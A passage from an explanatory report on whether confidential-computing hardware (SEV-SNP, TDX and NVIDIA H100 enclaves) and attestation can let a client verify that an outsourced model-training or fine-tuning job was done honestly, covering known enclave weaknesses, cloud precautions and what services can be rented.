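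Attackers have also broken enclaves through software alone. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *BLUEPRINT, BOOTSTRAP, AND BRIDGE*, cite a series of recent flaws in both SEV-SNP and TDX that needed updates from the manufacturers. A client should therefore check the version numbers in an attestation report as well as the signature. NVIDIA's system inherits these weaknesses because the protected virtual machine controls the GPU, so anyone who takes over the virtual machine has effectively defeated the GPU's protection too.

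Gu and colleagues also examined NVIDIA's part of the system, on an H100. NVIDIA publishes few details and keeps most of the software closed, so they had to reconstruct much of the design from patents and intercepted messages between components. They found that data travels between the processor and the GPU by several routes, each with its own format and protection. NVIDIA designed it this way partly to keep older software working, but the extra routes give an attacker more places to look for weaknesses and make the system harder to assess. The team reported its security findings to NVIDIA before publishing them. It tested only one GPU at a time because the server didn't support protection across several.

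Many attacks on enclaves reveal secrets without letting the attacker change the program. A client who cares more about honest training than confidentiality can avoid some of this risk by using enclaves that contain no secrets. VerifiableFL, a system in which several organisations train one model without pooling their data, uses such enclaves to protect the integrity of the calculation. But the hardware still needs a secret key to sign its reports, and this design doesn't protect against the theft of that key.

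The most practical precaution may be to require the contractor to train on machines in a large cloud company's data centre, where the contractor's staff can't easily attach a device to the server. The client then has to trust the cloud company and its employees, who do have physical access. This seems reasonable when the suspect is a small fine-tuning contractor, but the precaution doesn't help a client who suspects the cloud company.

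### What a client can rent

According to Lee and colleagues, Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offered virtual machines with processor protection by 2025, and Microsoft had begun to offer them with protected NVIDIA GPUs. Attestation on these general-purpose services shows what software a machine started with, but doesn't by itself connect a dataset to a set of weights. A client would still need a program like Laminator's to hash the data, run the training and sign the result, and someone to review that program.

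Fine-tuning with LoRA is probably the easiest place to start, because a moderate-sized job, such as fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter model that Xia and colleagues audited, fits on one H100. Larger jobs need several protected GPUs working together, and Ge and colleagues say that only the most recent hardware, such as the B200, fully supports this. They expect older GPUs to remain in use for years because replacing them is so expensive.
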